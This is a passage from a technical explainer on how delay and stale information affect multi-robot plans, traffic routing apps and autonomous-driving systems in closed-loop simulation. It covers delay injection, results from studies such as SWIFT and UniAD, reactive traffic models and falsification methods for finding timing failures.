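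Replanning can avoid some of this waiting. On an 8 × 8 grid with 20 robots and a 10% chance of delay, Atzmon and colleagues found that the order rule took 128 total steps and almost no computing time. Making a new plan after every delay took 111 steps but 27 s of computing, or about 1 s per plan. The step count excludes this computing time, which matters if the robots have to stand still or keep following the old plan during replanning. Making all the other robots wait whenever one was late took the most steps, 521.

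A less drastic remedy is to change who goes first. *Receding Horizon Re-ordering of Multi-Agent Execution Schedules* (Berndt, van Duijkeren and colleagues, 2023) describes how to do this while the vehicles are moving, for fleets that people or other traffic often delay. *Towards Holistic Approach to Robust Execution of MAPF Plans* (2025) proposes adjusting the times first, then the schedule, and finally the routes, using a measure similar to slack to assess the effect of a delay. Slack is the decision margin of the timetable. In the repaired example, A has one step of slack at X because it can be one step late without making B wait.

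When one robot in a large fleet runs late, it is easy to stop all the others until it recovers, but hard to find the repair that adds the fewest delays. *When Agents Break Down in Multiagent Path Finding* (2025) cites a proof that finding this minimum is "APX-hard", which means that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to it in every case.

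### Routing on old traffic reports

A warehouse controller can order a robot to wait, but a navigation app can only recommend a route. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two identical roads, A and B. A road with *x* cars takes 10 + x/50 minutes. With 500 cars on each, both take 20 minutes and no driver can save time by switching. Traffic researchers call this a Wardrop equilibrium.

Now suppose 600 drivers are on A and 400 on B. The report gives 22 minutes for A and 18 for B, so everyone takes B, which then takes 30 minutes. The next report gives 10 minutes for A and 30 for B, so everyone takes A. Each report is accurate when issued, yet every driver spends 30 minutes on the road instead of 20.

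The swings stop if only some drivers on the slower road switch, and fewer switch when the difference in travel time is small. The table shows the number of cars on A when a set percentage of those drivers switch for each minute they could save.

| Report | Everyone switches | 12% per minute | 8% per minute | 2% per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 2 | 0 | 312 | 408 | 552 |
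| 3 | 1,000 | 933 | 582 | 529 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 429 | 517 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 559 | 510 |

At 2% the traffic evens out smoothly, and at 8% it overshoots but settles. At 12% the swings grow until everyone switches at each report. In this example, the traffic settles only below about 10%.

In *Adaptive Routing with Stale Information*, Fischer and Vöcking (2005) proved a general version of this result for networks with many small users and a periodically updated bulletin board of travel times. If users always switch to the better route, traffic can oscillate however often the board is updated. If they switch with a probability that depends on the time saved, traffic converges to an equilibrium as long as updates are frequent enough. They found that oscillation is harder to avoid when the information is older or when travel time rises more steeply with traffic.

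The condition in *Dynamic Selfish Routing* (Fischer, 2007) is that the switching rate must fall in inverse proportion to both the time between updates and the steepest rise in travel time per additional car. Drivers must switch at half the rate if reports come half as often, or if each additional car causes twice as much delay. In the example, either change would lower the limit from about 10% to 5% per minute saved.

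### The size of the swings

Real drivers don't all decide at the same moment. Scherrer, Legner and colleagues (2020), in *Incentivizing Stable Path Selection in Future Internet Architectures*, model users who reconsider at random times, on average *r* times per unit of time, using information of age *T*. They study internet traffic, but the equation applies to any two equal routes. If everyone who reconsiders takes the route last reported faster, the share on the busier route peaks at

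1 − 1/(2e^(rT))

and a full swing there and back takes (2/r) · ln(2e^(rT) − 1). If drivers reconsider every ten minutes on average, this gives:

| Age of report | Peak share on one road | Time for a full swing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 55% | 4 min |
| 5 min | 70% | 17 min |
| 10 min | 82% | 30 min |

Fresher reports make the swings smaller and faster, but they disappear only when the reports have no delay at all.

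Scherrer and colleagues also simulated the gradual rule, in which the chance of switching is *μ* times the difference in cost. With *r* = 1 and *T* = 2, traffic settled smoothly when *μ* was 0.1, overshot before settling when it was 0.5, and kept oscillating when it was 1. Near an even split, the rule becomes the delayed-correction equation for a following car with *k* = *rμ*. The π/2 limit therefore applies, and for these values of *r* and *T*, traffic settles only if *μ* is below 0.79.

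Gradual switching requires some users to stay on the slower route, so a user who switches at once saves time if everyone else switches slowly. Scherrer and colleagues therefore conclude that self-interested users won't follow the rule unless it is enforced, and propose either limiting how many may switch or making switching burdensome. A navigation company could build gradual switching into its app, but a competitor that always recommended the faster road would give its users quicker trips, at least while it had few users.

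On real roads, congestion can also make the reports older. *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009) describes an earlier simulation in which travel times on two equivalent routes oscillated because each report came from the last car to finish the route. If a jam raises the trip from 20 to 40 minutes, the car that just finished chose its route 40 minutes ago, and its report may not reflect a new jam forming at the entrance.

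### Testing a routing system

Swings between roads appear only in a closed-loop test, not in a replay of recorded traffic. The initial traffic also matters. *Navigation Systems May Deteriorate Stability in Traffic Networks* (2020) proves that in its model, where drivers choose again at every junction, traffic that starts at a Wardrop equilibrium stays there if the inflow is constant. A simulation that starts with balanced roads could therefore run without trouble and not show how the system responds to an accident. Testers should start with uneven traffic or close a lane partway through.

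They can then vary the age of the reports, for example from zero to 20 minutes, and log the time of every route change. If the swings become longer and larger with older reports, as in the table above, old information is the likely cause. Swings that keep the same period probably have another cause, such as traffic lights or shift changes.

A small increase in the share of drivers using the app can abruptly change the result. Suppose that in the two-road example, 60% of the drivers without the app always take A and 40% always take B, while all app users take the road last reported faster. If 10% of drivers use the app, they move to B, which then has 460 cars and stays faster, so they never switch again. If 20% use it, their move puts 520 cars on B, which makes it slower, so they switch back to A and the swings begin. The swings occur when more than one driver in six uses the app. A pilot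 with 10% of drivers would show only a benefit, with app users taking 19.2 minutes instead of the 20.8 on A.

The travel-time forecast needs the same kind of test. Testers can compare a forecast that repeats the last report, one that extends the recent trend, and one that counts the cars the system is about to send. The third can balance traffic between the roads only if it correctly estimates how many drivers use the system. In the example, a system used by 20% of drivers should send 90% of its users to B, which puts 500 cars on each road. If 50% of drivers use the system and it still sends 90% of them to B, B gets 650 cars and takes 23 minutes, while A takes 17.

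Tests should also vary these settings together, since a report age that is harmless with few users may cause swings with many. Variance-based sensitivity analysis can measure these combined effects. For each route change, the log should include the reported and actual travel times on both roads, the age of the report, and how many other drivers switched at about the same time. The reported difference in travel time is the decision margin, and comparing it with the actual difference shows which changes a fresher report would have reversed.

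## Adding delay in closed-loop simulation

A closed-loop test shows the consequences of a late decision only if the simulated world keeps moving while the agent computes. Most driving simulators pause the world during that time, so engineers have to add the delay themselves. The result then depends on how they add it, what the vehicle does during the delay, and how the simulated traffic reacts.

### Why a paused simulator hides latency

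Many driving benchmarks run on CARLA, an open-source simulator. In its synchronous mode, CARLA sends the agent the current camera images and waits for a command. It then advances the simulation by a fixed step, 0.05 s by default, and sends the next images. The simulated time between images doesn't depend on how long the agent takes to answer, so an agent that takes 10 s gets the same score as one that sends the same commands in 10 ms.

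Faster software can therefore leave a driving score unchanged. *FlashDrive* (2026) cut the time per step in AlpaSim, another driving simulator, from 1,150 to 463 ms, including the simulator's rendering. Driving quality stayed about the same, and the paper presents the saving as a way to run more test drives on the same computers. If the whole saving came from the driving software, a real car at 15 m/s would act about 10 m sooner.

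Some researchers measure latency in a separate run. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) describes a system that skips the driving model on about 71% of steps. Its latency was measured by replaying stored inputs outside CARLA. With one driving model, median latency fell by 80% but mean latency fell by only 48%. With another, the median fell from 171 to 107 ms while the mean rose from 139 to 155 ms, because occasional updates took much longer. The driving scores come from other runs, so we cannot tell from them whether those slow steps would have come at dangerous moments.

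CARLA also has an asynchronous mode, in which the scene keeps moving while the agent computes, but Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Software-Hardware Co-Optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* that the simulator and the agent then do not share a clock. The simulator can produce frames faster than the agent can accept them, which loses data and can crash the run. Ji and colleagues also note that nuPlan and Waymax, two simulators built on recorded traffic, leave out sensor latency. A real car, such as the Corolla that models drove in DrivingBench, does not pause while the model computes.

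### Injecting a delay step by step

Delay injection keeps the stable synchronous mode but makes the agent's commands late in simulated time:

1. At simulated time *t*, give the agent the scene as it is at that moment.
2. Pause the simulator until the agent has computed its command, however long that takes.
3. Run the simulator forward by the chosen delay *d* while the vehicle keeps applying its old command.
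4. Apply the new command at t + d.
5. Read the scene again and repeat until the route ends.
6. Run the same routes at every value of *d*, including zero, with the same set of random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the simulator's random choices, such as where traffic appears.

The value of *d* should cover the full delay that the simulator leaves out. On the electric van that Huang and colleagues tested, inference made up only about two-thirds of DriveVA's delay from image to plan. A test that injected inference time alone would omit the rest, along with any delay in braking and steering.

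Testers can also delay the images instead of the commands. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) describes a simulated copy of a small robot car that stores recent camera frames and gives the driving network an old one. The delay ranged from 0 to 300 ms on four routes. This method changes the age of the images without changing how often the network decides. The results apply only to the speed tested, 0.15 m/s, at which the car moves less than 5 cm in 300 ms, compared with 4.5 m at 15 m/s.

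The simulator may add a delay of its own. *Beyond Planning* fitted a vehicle model to CARLA and found that about 7% of command changes took effect one control period (0.05 s) late. The suspected cause was that the software sending the commands was out of step with the simulation. A test should therefore log when each command takes effect, because even a run labeled "0 ms" may contain some late commands.

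This kind of experiment predates today's large driving models. *Suraksha* (Zhao, Hari and colleagues, 2021) varied the errors, delay and camera rate of an industrial driving system's perception software and measured the effect on safety. The system tolerated up to 10% noise and delay even in harder scenarios, and its cameras could run more slowly to save power. The demands on perception changed with the difficulty of the scene. A year later, Hsiao and colleagues based their method for calculating the frame rate each camera needs on that observation.

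### The SWIFT experiment

The clearest recent measurements come from *SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a driving system that uses two graphics processors. One updates a large video model of the scene once a second. The other combines the latest finished update with current camera images and plans every 100 ms, taking about 110 ms per decision.

The tests used Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes with situations such as merging and emergency braking. Running each route with three seeds gave 660 runs per delay. The driving score, out of 100, combines the distance completed with penalties for infractions. A route counts as a success only if the car finishes it without an infraction.

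| Injected delay | Driving score | Successful routes | Successes with each seed, out of 220 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 80.3 | 56.4% | 125, 122, 125 |
| 100 ms | 75.6 | 52.1% | 112, 117, 115 |
| 500 ms | 50.2 | 16.7% | 41, 36, 33 |
| 1,000 ms | 11.3 | 0.9% | 2, 1, 3 |

The drop at 100 ms is small but consistent, since the worst seed without delay still beat the best seed with it. Because 100 ms is close to SWIFT's real latency, 75.6 is a more realistic score than 80.3. The choice of measure affects how serious a delay looks. At 500 ms, the driving score was 37% lower than without delay, but the success rate was 70% lower.

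Bench2Drive's standard test waits for each decision, so its rankings ignore differences in latency. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, UniDrive-WM scores 79.3, one point below SWIFT, although it takes 2.5 s per decision. That score doesn't show how UniDrive-WM would drive with its own latency included. It would also be unfair to compare it with SWIFT's score of 75.6, which includes delay.

However, the experiment combines the effects of delay and less frequent replanning. SWIFT read the scene again only after the previous command had taken effect, so the injected delay also set the replanning period. Instead of deciding ten times a second, it decided twice a second with a 500 ms delay and once a second with a 1,000 ms delay. With the 500 ms delay, the information behind a command was 0.5 s old when the command took effect and 1.0 s old when the next one replaced it. If SWIFT had kept deciding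 every 0.1 s with the same delay, the information would never have been more than 0.6 s old.

The step from 0 to 100 ms avoids most of this problem because SWIFT normally decides every 0.1 s. This comparison suggests that the delay alone lowered the success rate by about 4 percentage points. The much larger drop at 500 ms could come from the longer delay, the longer period or both, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

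Wang and colleagues conclude that closed-loop driving requires a latency of about 100 ms. Their results indicate that 100 ms is workable for SWIFT and 500 ms is far too slow under this protocol, but they tested no latencies in between. SWIFT's limit could lie anywhere in that range, and other systems could have different limits.

Even in the 0 ms runs, the video model's view of the scene was 1.0 to 1.9 s old at every decision, and SWIFT relied on the current images to make up for that. When the researchers removed those images without retraining the system, success fell by 16.8 points. On the emergency-braking routes, it fell from 88% to 62%.

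### What the vehicle does between updates

In SWIFT, the simulated car held its throttle, brake and steering fixed until the next command. That is a pessimistic assumption for a system that outputs a path for the next 4 s, since a real car could keep steering along that path while it waited.

*Beyond Planning* shows how much this matters. Its driving network, DIVA, has a perception stage, a planner that outputs a path and a target speed, and a small control network that converts the path and speed into driving commands. The experiment mentioned earlier, with slower perception and 0.1 s of latency, compared three ways of driving between updates on 52 difficult Bench2Drive routes.

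| Between perception updates | Result at lower perception rates |
|---|---|
| Hold the last command | Driving score collapses at five updates a second |
| Run DIVA's control network 20 times a second | Driving score barely changes |
| Run a conventional controller 20 times a second | Driving score stays close to normal |

Both fast controllers shift the last planned path to account for the car's movement since the image was taken, then use the car's current speed to correct its movement toward that path. Neither has newer information about other traffic. The control network has the advantage of receiving the age of the perception data and having trained partly on perception delayed by 0.25 or 0.5 s. But the conventional controller also coped with the delay, so much of the benefit seems to come from continuing to correct the car's own movement.

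The collapse also reflects how long the car held each command. DIVA normally replaces a command after 0.05 s, but at five updates a second the car held it for 0.2 s. At that rate the images were at most 0.3 s old, which is fresher than in SWIFT's 500 ms test, so neither experiment gives a general limit on image age.

A fast controller cannot bypass a delay between itself and the vehicle, because every correction has to pass through it. The researchers also tested this kind of delay, on 16 routes without other traffic. DIVA stayed stable, but a conventional controller that tried to cancel estimated disturbances became much less accurate and less smooth. Delaying only perception would not reveal that weakness.

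### A small experiment that separates the causes

To vary delay and period separately, the simulator needs a queue of pending commands. At each planning step, the agent reads the scene, and the simulator queues the resulting command to take effect after the chosen delay. The next planning step starts one period later, even if earlier commands are still waiting. With a delay of 0.5 s and a period of 0.1 s, five commands are in progress at once, much like in a pipeline where perception, planning and control work on successive frames at the same time.

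Five settings are enough for a first test:

| Setting | Delay | Period | Age of information behind the current command | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.1 to 0.2 s | 0.15 s |
| Longer delay | 0.5 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 to 0.6 s | 0.55 s |
| Longer period | 0.1 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 to 0.6 s | 0.35 s |
| Both longer | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 to 1.0 s | 0.75 s |
| Varying delay | 0.3 or 0.7 s at random | 0.5 s | 0.3 to 1.2 s | 0.75 s |

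The "longer delay" and "longer period" settings each change one variable from the baseline. If performance drops more under "both longer" than the sum of the drops under those two settings, delay and period worsen each other's effects. The "varying delay" setting has the same average delay, period and average age as "both longer", so any difference in performance between the two comes from jitter. Its delays vary by less than one period, which keeps the commands in order.

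The speed correction used earlier for a following car shows what to expect. Suppose the car reads its speed difference every *P* seconds, and the correction takes effect one period later and stays in force for one period. If *xₙ* is the difference at the *n*th reading and *k* the gain, then

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − kP·xₙ₋₁

A car that starts 1 m/s too fast never settles if the gain *k* is 2 per second and the period *P* and delay are both 0.5 s. Its speed difference goes 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and so on. The swings die out if the car gets a new reading every 0.1 s, even with the same gain and delay. They die out only if the gain is below 10 per second in the baseline, 6.7 with the longer period, 2.8 with the longer delay and 2.0 with both. Delay matters more than period for this correction, but a driving network could behave differently.

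The simulation should run twice at each of the five settings, once with held commands and once with a fast controller following the last path. The test also needs routes on which timing can change the outcome. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) analyzes sharp turns and long curves separately because instability appears there first. Left turns with gaps from 4.5 to 6.5 s would be useful for testing decisions because many cases would fall near the 5 s threshold.

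With 40 scenarios and five seeds, each setting has 200 runs, and the whole experiment has 2,000. If about half the runs succeed, the margin of error for one setting is roughly 7 percentage points. Comparing the same scenario and seed across settings usually detects smaller differences. A simple simulator makes this many runs practical. Peng and colleagues tested their delivery robot's planner in a simulator that had no images or physics engine, with separate settings for control period, replanning period and delay. It ran hundreds of episodes in minutes, though it could not test perception.

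### Fixed and measured delays

Two other studies from 2026 added delay in different ways. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, by Weng and Yun, used fixed delays, while Ji and colleagues measured the agent's computing time at every step and advanced the simulator to match.

| | Weng and Yun | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the delay | Chosen in advance | Measured at each step |
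| Delays | 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 ms | Whatever the software takes, rounded down to a multiple of 50 ms |
| Replanning period | 50 ms for the two shortest delays, then equal to the delay | Follows the delay |
| Jitter | None | Included |
| Between commands | Hold the last command | Hold the last command |
| Size of each test | 12 runs | 220 routes |

Weng and Yun's comparison of 0 and 50 ms changes only the delay. From 100 ms upward, delay and period grow together, as they do in SWIFT. Completion stayed above 90% up to 100 ms and fell to between 0 and 8% at 200 ms, but the test can't show whether the longer delay, the longer period or both caused the drop. The number of runs also limits what the test can show about safety, because twelve runs without a collision rule out only a true collision rate above 22%, with 95% confidence.

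Their definition of success is also more lenient than Bench2Drive's, because a car can collide, recover and still complete the route. With full-size images and a 150 ms delay, the car completed 92% of its routes but collided on 58%, so the completion rate alone would make that delay look safe.

Ji and colleagues' method captures variation that a fixed delay leaves out, but it underestimates each delay. The number of control updates the agent misses is

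n = max(0, ⌊t / 0.05⌋ − 1)

where *t* is the computing time in seconds and the brackets mean rounding down. At 0.13 s, the agent misses one update and keeps its old command for two steps, or 0.10 s. Anything under 0.10 s misses none. Rounding up would be the cautious choice. The timer also covers only the agent's own computing, on a powerful server, so it leaves out sensor, transport and actuator delays.

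They tested UniAD, a well-known driving network, at fixed rates and with its measured, varying latency.

| UniAD test | Decisions per second | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | 1 | 32.9 |
| Fixed rate | 2 | 33.5 |
| Fixed rate | 10 | 37.6 |
| Fixed rate | 20 | 39.5 |
| Fixed rate | 30 | 40.2 |
| Measured latency | 2.3 on average | 30.7 |
| Measured latency, without the occupancy module | 2.6 on average | 35.9 |

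UniAD scored lower with its real latency than at a fixed rate of one decision per second, even though the real latency let it decide more than twice as often on average. The gap is only about 2 points, and neighboring fixed rates also differ by that much, but Ji and colleagues found a likely cause. UniAD's occupancy module predicts where there will be free space. When it detects a possible collision, it triggers an extra calculation that takes more than 150 ms, so UniAD decides more slowly when there is an obstacle ahead.

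Removing the module raised the score by 5 points while barely changing the average rate. That supports the explanation, but the removal also changes the information the planner receives. Running both versions without latency would show how much of the gain comes from timing. Simulating a fixed delay equal to the average, or random jitter, would not have revealed the problem, because these delays depend on the scene.

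Latency also affected two other networks differently. VAD's score fell from 42.4 in the standard test to 31.9, while TCP's stayed almost unchanged at 42.6. Ji and colleagues credit TCP's small size, which lets it run 20 times a second. But TCP's speed relative to surrounding traffic was also little more than a third of VAD's, so its car moved less during any delay. Testing both networks at the same speed would separate these explanations.

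UniAD's score fell by about 15% when its rate dropped from 20 to 2 decisions a second, while SWIFT's fell by 37% at 500 ms. The smaller drop doesn't show that UniAD tolerates delay better, because UniAD scored about 40 at best. It was already failing on many routes for other reasons, so it had fewer successes to lose.

### Replayed and reactive traffic

The behavior of the simulated drivers also affects how harmful a late decision looks. Replayed traffic follows a recording regardless of what the agent does, while reactive traffic responds according to a driver model, which may be a formula or a trained network. Replay is still common. For example, one track of a 2026 driving challenge, described in *Lao Siji* (2026), tests systems in AlpaSim with all other road users repeating their recorded movements.

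A common formula for reactive traffic is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration to

a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here *a* is the car's maximum acceleration, *v* its speed, *v₀* the speed its driver wants, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead and *s** the gap the driver wants at the current speeds. The basic formula has no response time, so if the agent pulls in too close ahead, the simulated driver brakes in the same time step, which no person could do.

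In the left-turn example, the agent used an observation 0.5 s old and turned when the oncoming car was 4.83 s away, although it needed 5.0 s. The result of that one mistake depends on the traffic:

| Oncoming car | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Replay of a driver who held their speed | Conflict, although very light braking would have prevented it |
| Replay of a driver who slowed for the human's turn | Possibly no conflict, because the recorded car slows whatever the agent does |
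| Reactive driver who responds at once | No conflict, with braking of only 0.2 m/s² |
| Reactive driver who responds after 4 s | Hard braking at 5 m/s² |
| Reactive driver who ignores crossing cars | Conflict, as in the first replay |

Replay can also penalize harmless hesitation. If the agent moves off from a green light 1.5 s later than the human did, and the recorded car behind followed 1.5 s after the human, that car drives into the agent, whereas a real driver would have waited. Some scores count only collisions that are the agent's fault, which removes this penalty but may also hide cases where the agent braked late and hard for no good reason.

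*nuPlan-R* (2025) measures how much the traffic model affects planners' scores. It replaces nuPlan's IDM traffic with a trained model of how drivers react, then tests the same planners in both. As a check, it also runs the human driver's recorded path. The table shows scores out of 100 for randomly chosen scenarios and for difficult ones.

| Driver of the ego vehicle | Random, IDM traffic | Random, trained traffic | Difficult, IDM traffic | Difficult, trained traffic |
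|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner, a trained planner | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |

When the human's recorded drive is replayed in IDM traffic, it loses about a quarter of the available points, although the original drive was fine. The other cars no longer move as they did in the recording, and the recorded path cannot adapt to them. In one example from the paper, an IDM car always takes the right of way because it does not react to the ego vehicle. The trained traffic yields there, as human drivers do at that junction.

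The traffic model also changes which planner looks better. On the difficult scenarios, PDM-Closed leads by 6.4 points in IDM traffic and trails by 8.4 in trained traffic. This comparison varies the traffic rather than the agent's timing, but differences this large could easily hide or exaggerate the effect of a 100 ms delay. Trained traffic isn't necessarily the safer choice for a timing test, because drivers who yield realistically most of the time will compensate for many late decisions, and the test may contain few drivers who are looking away.

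Testers can test each delay in both replayed and reactive traffic, giving the reactive drivers a range of response times, such as 0.7, 1.5 and 4 s. If a delay causes conflicts only with the slowest drivers, the agent is relying on others to pay attention. If a delay causes conflicts only in replay, testers should check whether a small, ordinary reaction from the other drivers would have prevented them.

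### What simulation leaves out

The remaining gaps are easier to see in racing, where cars have little grip or time to spare. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (Maghsoumi and Fallah, 2026) divides the differences between simulated and real cars into three groups. Physical differences include tires, road surface and actuators. Sensing differences include drifting position estimates and sensors that deliver data at different times. Execution differences arise because perception, planning and control compete for processing time on the same computer, while simulators often assume that every computation takes a fixed time.

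A late position estimate makes a car steer too late, and the sharper correction it then needs may exceed the grip of a real tire but not that of a simplified simulated one. A delay that looks safe in simulation can therefore be too long on a slippery track. Maghsoumi and Fallah recommend testing injected delay, position errors, slower control, changed friction and partial sensor loss, and reporting the full range of latencies instead of an average.

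They also describe a "performance flip", in which the controller that ranks highest in simulation does worse than others on a real car. They offer a framework rather than new measurements, and their graph of performance dropping sharply with latency is only an illustration. Better evidence for such sharp drops comes from SWIFT and from Weng and Yun's tests, which measured them, although in simulation.

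A hardware-in-the-loop test can check the execution timing. The driving software runs on the vehicle's own computer, alongside its usual background programs, while a simulator supplies sensor data in real time without pausing. The test therefore includes real queues, competing programs and slow cycles, including those that occur only in crowded scenes. Testers can then add the recorded delays to the cheaper synchronous simulation, matching each slow cycle to the scene that caused it. Weng and Yun list this kind of test, along with jitter, as future work.

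Track tests check the parts that are still simulated, such as the brakes, tires and sensors. The small robot car is a simple example of this, since the same network drives both the physical car and its simulated copy. The researchers plotted simulated steering error against delay and marked the median camera delay measured on the real car. They caution that a constant delay differs from one that comes in bursts, so the slowest frames are a better guide to the safety margin than the median.

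For a full-size car, testers can repeat a few cases close to where the simulated car began to fail, using a soft dummy vehicle. They should add the same delays to the real software and test at least two controllers to see whether their ranking changes. Regulators also expect this kind of comparison before they rely on simulation results. Suppose the simulated car starts hitting the dummy at an added delay of 0.4 s, but the real one does so at 0.2 s. Testers can use the log to find where the difference arises. If the brake command comes later than in simulation, the simulator is missing a sensing or computing delay. If the command comes on time but the car slows later or less, the error is in the model of the brakes or tires.

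## Searching for the timing that causes failure

Delay injection shows how an agent behaves at the delays a tester chooses. A failure may occur only when, for example, one cycle runs slow at a particular moment and an oncoming car speeds up slightly. There are too many such combinations to try by hand, so testers define what counts as harm and then run programs that search for harmful combinations or estimate how often they occur.

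### What to measure

One option is to run the planner twice on the same scene, once with current data and once with old data, and count how often its choice changes. This count gives every change equal weight, even though in the left-turn example waiting unnecessarily loses a few seconds and going when it should have waited may cause a crash. Measuring the lost decision margin also detects cases where the delay brought the agent closer to a wrong choice without causing one. Collisions are the clearest evidence of harm, but they are rare and depend on whether the other driver brakes.

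Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, measure the harm by the planner's own standards. Many planners give each possible action an expected utility, a number that combines safety, comfort and progress, and choose the action with the highest one. Let *a** be the best action when the planner has the correct scene. For any other action *a*, the change in the lead of *a** is

Δ(a) = [U_error(a*) − U_error(a)] − [U_true(a*) − U_true(a)]

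where *U_true* is the expected utility with the correct scene and *U_error* the expected utility with the erroneous one. The score is the lowest value of Δ over all the actions, so it records the largest drop in the lead.

In one of Li and Yang's examples, a car approaches a traffic cone. Hitting the cone has a penalty of 10, and an emergency stop has a penalty of 5. The cone is actually off to the side, so driving on has no penalty and is better than stopping by 5. If perception wrongly places the cone in the car's path, driving on has a penalty of 10 and is worse than stopping by 5. The error's score is the change in this difference, from 5 to −5, or −10. An error that reduced the difference from 5 to 1 would score −4, even though the car would still drive on. An error that moved the cone from one harmless spot to another would score zero. Li and Yang call the part of an error that affects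 the comparison between actions "planning-critical" and the rest "planning-invariant".

Ranking errors by how much they change the car's planned path can put a less serious error first. For example, a false cone may send the car on a long detour, while a worse error shifts its path only slightly but makes it hit a real cone. Ten drivers judged which of two errors was more serious. When the utility score disagreed with an older measure based on changes in the car's behavior, the drivers sided with the utility score 61% of the time.

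Li and Yang tested perception errors, but the same calculation works for delay if the old scene replaces the erroneous one. The score depends on the planner, so if the planner penalizes a near miss too lightly, the score also understates the harm. Scores from different planners cannot be compared for the same reason.

### Changing one input at a time

The simplest search is a sweep, in which testers change one input and hold the others at their usual values. *Sensitivity Analysis for Vehicle Dynamics Models* (Nolte, Schubert et al., 2020) distinguishes local methods, which measure the effect of a small change around an expected value, from global methods, which cover the whole range of every input. Global methods need many more simulations. The more detailed of the paper's two car models has 39 parameters, so trying one alternative value for each parameter separately takes 40 runs, including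 the starting point, while trying every combination of two values per parameter takes about 550 billion.

However, a sweep misses errors that matter only in combination, such as the 0.2 s delay and the 0.2 m/s² acceleration in the left-turn example.

### Sobol indices

Variance-based sensitivity analysis changes all the inputs at once and works out how much of the variation in the result comes from each. The Sobol index of an input *xᵢ* is

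Sᵢ = Var(E[M | xᵢ]) / Var(M)

where *M* is the result. The numerator takes the average result for each value of *xᵢ* and measures how much those averages vary. Whatever the individual indices leave unexplained comes from combinations. If the delay and the acceleration in the last example each occur half the time, independently, a quarter of the turns are wrong. Each error alone accounts for a third of the variance, and the remaining third comes from their combination, which the sweep missed.

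To estimate the indices, testers draw two random sets of *N* input combinations. For each input, they copy the first set and replace that input's values with those from the second. With *k* inputs, this takes N(k + 2) runs, or 5,000 runs for three inputs and N = 1,000.

For the left turn, suppose the margin is the oncoming car's arrival time minus the time the agent needs to clear the lane, minus the delay. If the three vary independently, their variances add up:

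| Input | Standard deviation | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival time | 0.4 s | 0.16 | 62% |
| Clearing time | 0.3 s | 0.09 | 35% |
| Delay | 0.1 s | 0.01 | 4% |

Delay may matter more than these figures suggest, because very different computers can have the same standard deviation of 0.1 s and the same 4% share. One might vary by about 0.1 s on every cycle. Another might take exactly 0.2 s on nearly every cycle and 1 s on one cycle in 63.

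On the second computer, the rare delay can change the correct choice from turning to waiting. If the oncoming car will arrive in 5.9 s and the agent needs 5.0 s, the margin is 0.7 s with the usual delay and −0.1 s with the rare 1 s delay. If the agent makes many turns in front of cars that arrive after 6.7 s on average, and arrival and clearing times follow normal distributions, about 0.13% of turns are too late with the usual delay and 8% with the 1 s delay. The slow cycles therefore cause about half of all late turns, although they make up 1.6% of cycles and delay accounts for 4% of the variance. Sobol indices measure each input's share of the variance, so an input with a small index can still cause much of the risk.

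Simply adding the shares also requires the inputs to be independent. Latency and gaps are not, because heavy traffic affects both, so testers should sample them together from recorded drives.

### Scoring how nearly a requirement fails

Falsification is a search for inputs that break a stated requirement. Testers write the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold and when. For the left turn it could be

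always[0, 5 s] (distance > 0)

where *distance* is how far the oncoming car still is from the crossing point. The formula requires that the car not reach that point during the 5 s the agent needs.

A program then gives each simulated run a robustness score, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it does not. For "always", the score is the lowest value during the period, and for "eventually" it is the highest. If two conditions both have to hold, the lower score counts. With the car 80 m away at 15 m/s, a delay *d* and an acceleration *a* during the turn, the score in meters is

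5 − 15d − 12.5a

The search works as follows:

1. Simulate one set of inputs and calculate the score.
2. Change the inputs and simulate again.
3. Use the scores to choose the next inputs, usually favoring those that lowered the score.
4. Stop when the score is negative or the runs are used up.

A short search might go like this:

| Run | Delay | Acceleration | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 0 m/s² | 5.0 m |
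| 2 | 0.1 s | 0 m/s² | 3.5 m |
| 3 | 0.1 s | 0.1 m/s² | 2.25 m |
| 4 | 0.2 s | 0.1 m/s² | 0.75 m |
| 5 | 0.2 s | 0.2 m/s² | −0.5 m |

If the program reported only pass or fail, runs 1 to 4 would look the same and give the search no direction. The program can also report when a run came closest to failing and which condition it nearly failed. *Local Descent For Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) describes how the tool S-TaLiRo finds both. Moving the simulated path toward the unsafe region at that moment usually lowers the score.

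A real driving system is less regular than this formula, so a search that accepts only changes that lower the score can stop where every small change raises it, even though a failure exists elsewhere. To avoid this, methods such as simulated annealing accept some changes that raise the score.

Timing assumptions can be part of the requirement itself. In *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019) wrote the RSS following rule in temporal logic and used S-TaLiRo to score recorded traffic against it. Assuming that human drivers react quickly, they found few violations. The result depends on that assumption because the response time determines both the safe gap and the deadline for braking. They did not search for failures, but the same formula could guide a search.

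### Robustness in value and in time

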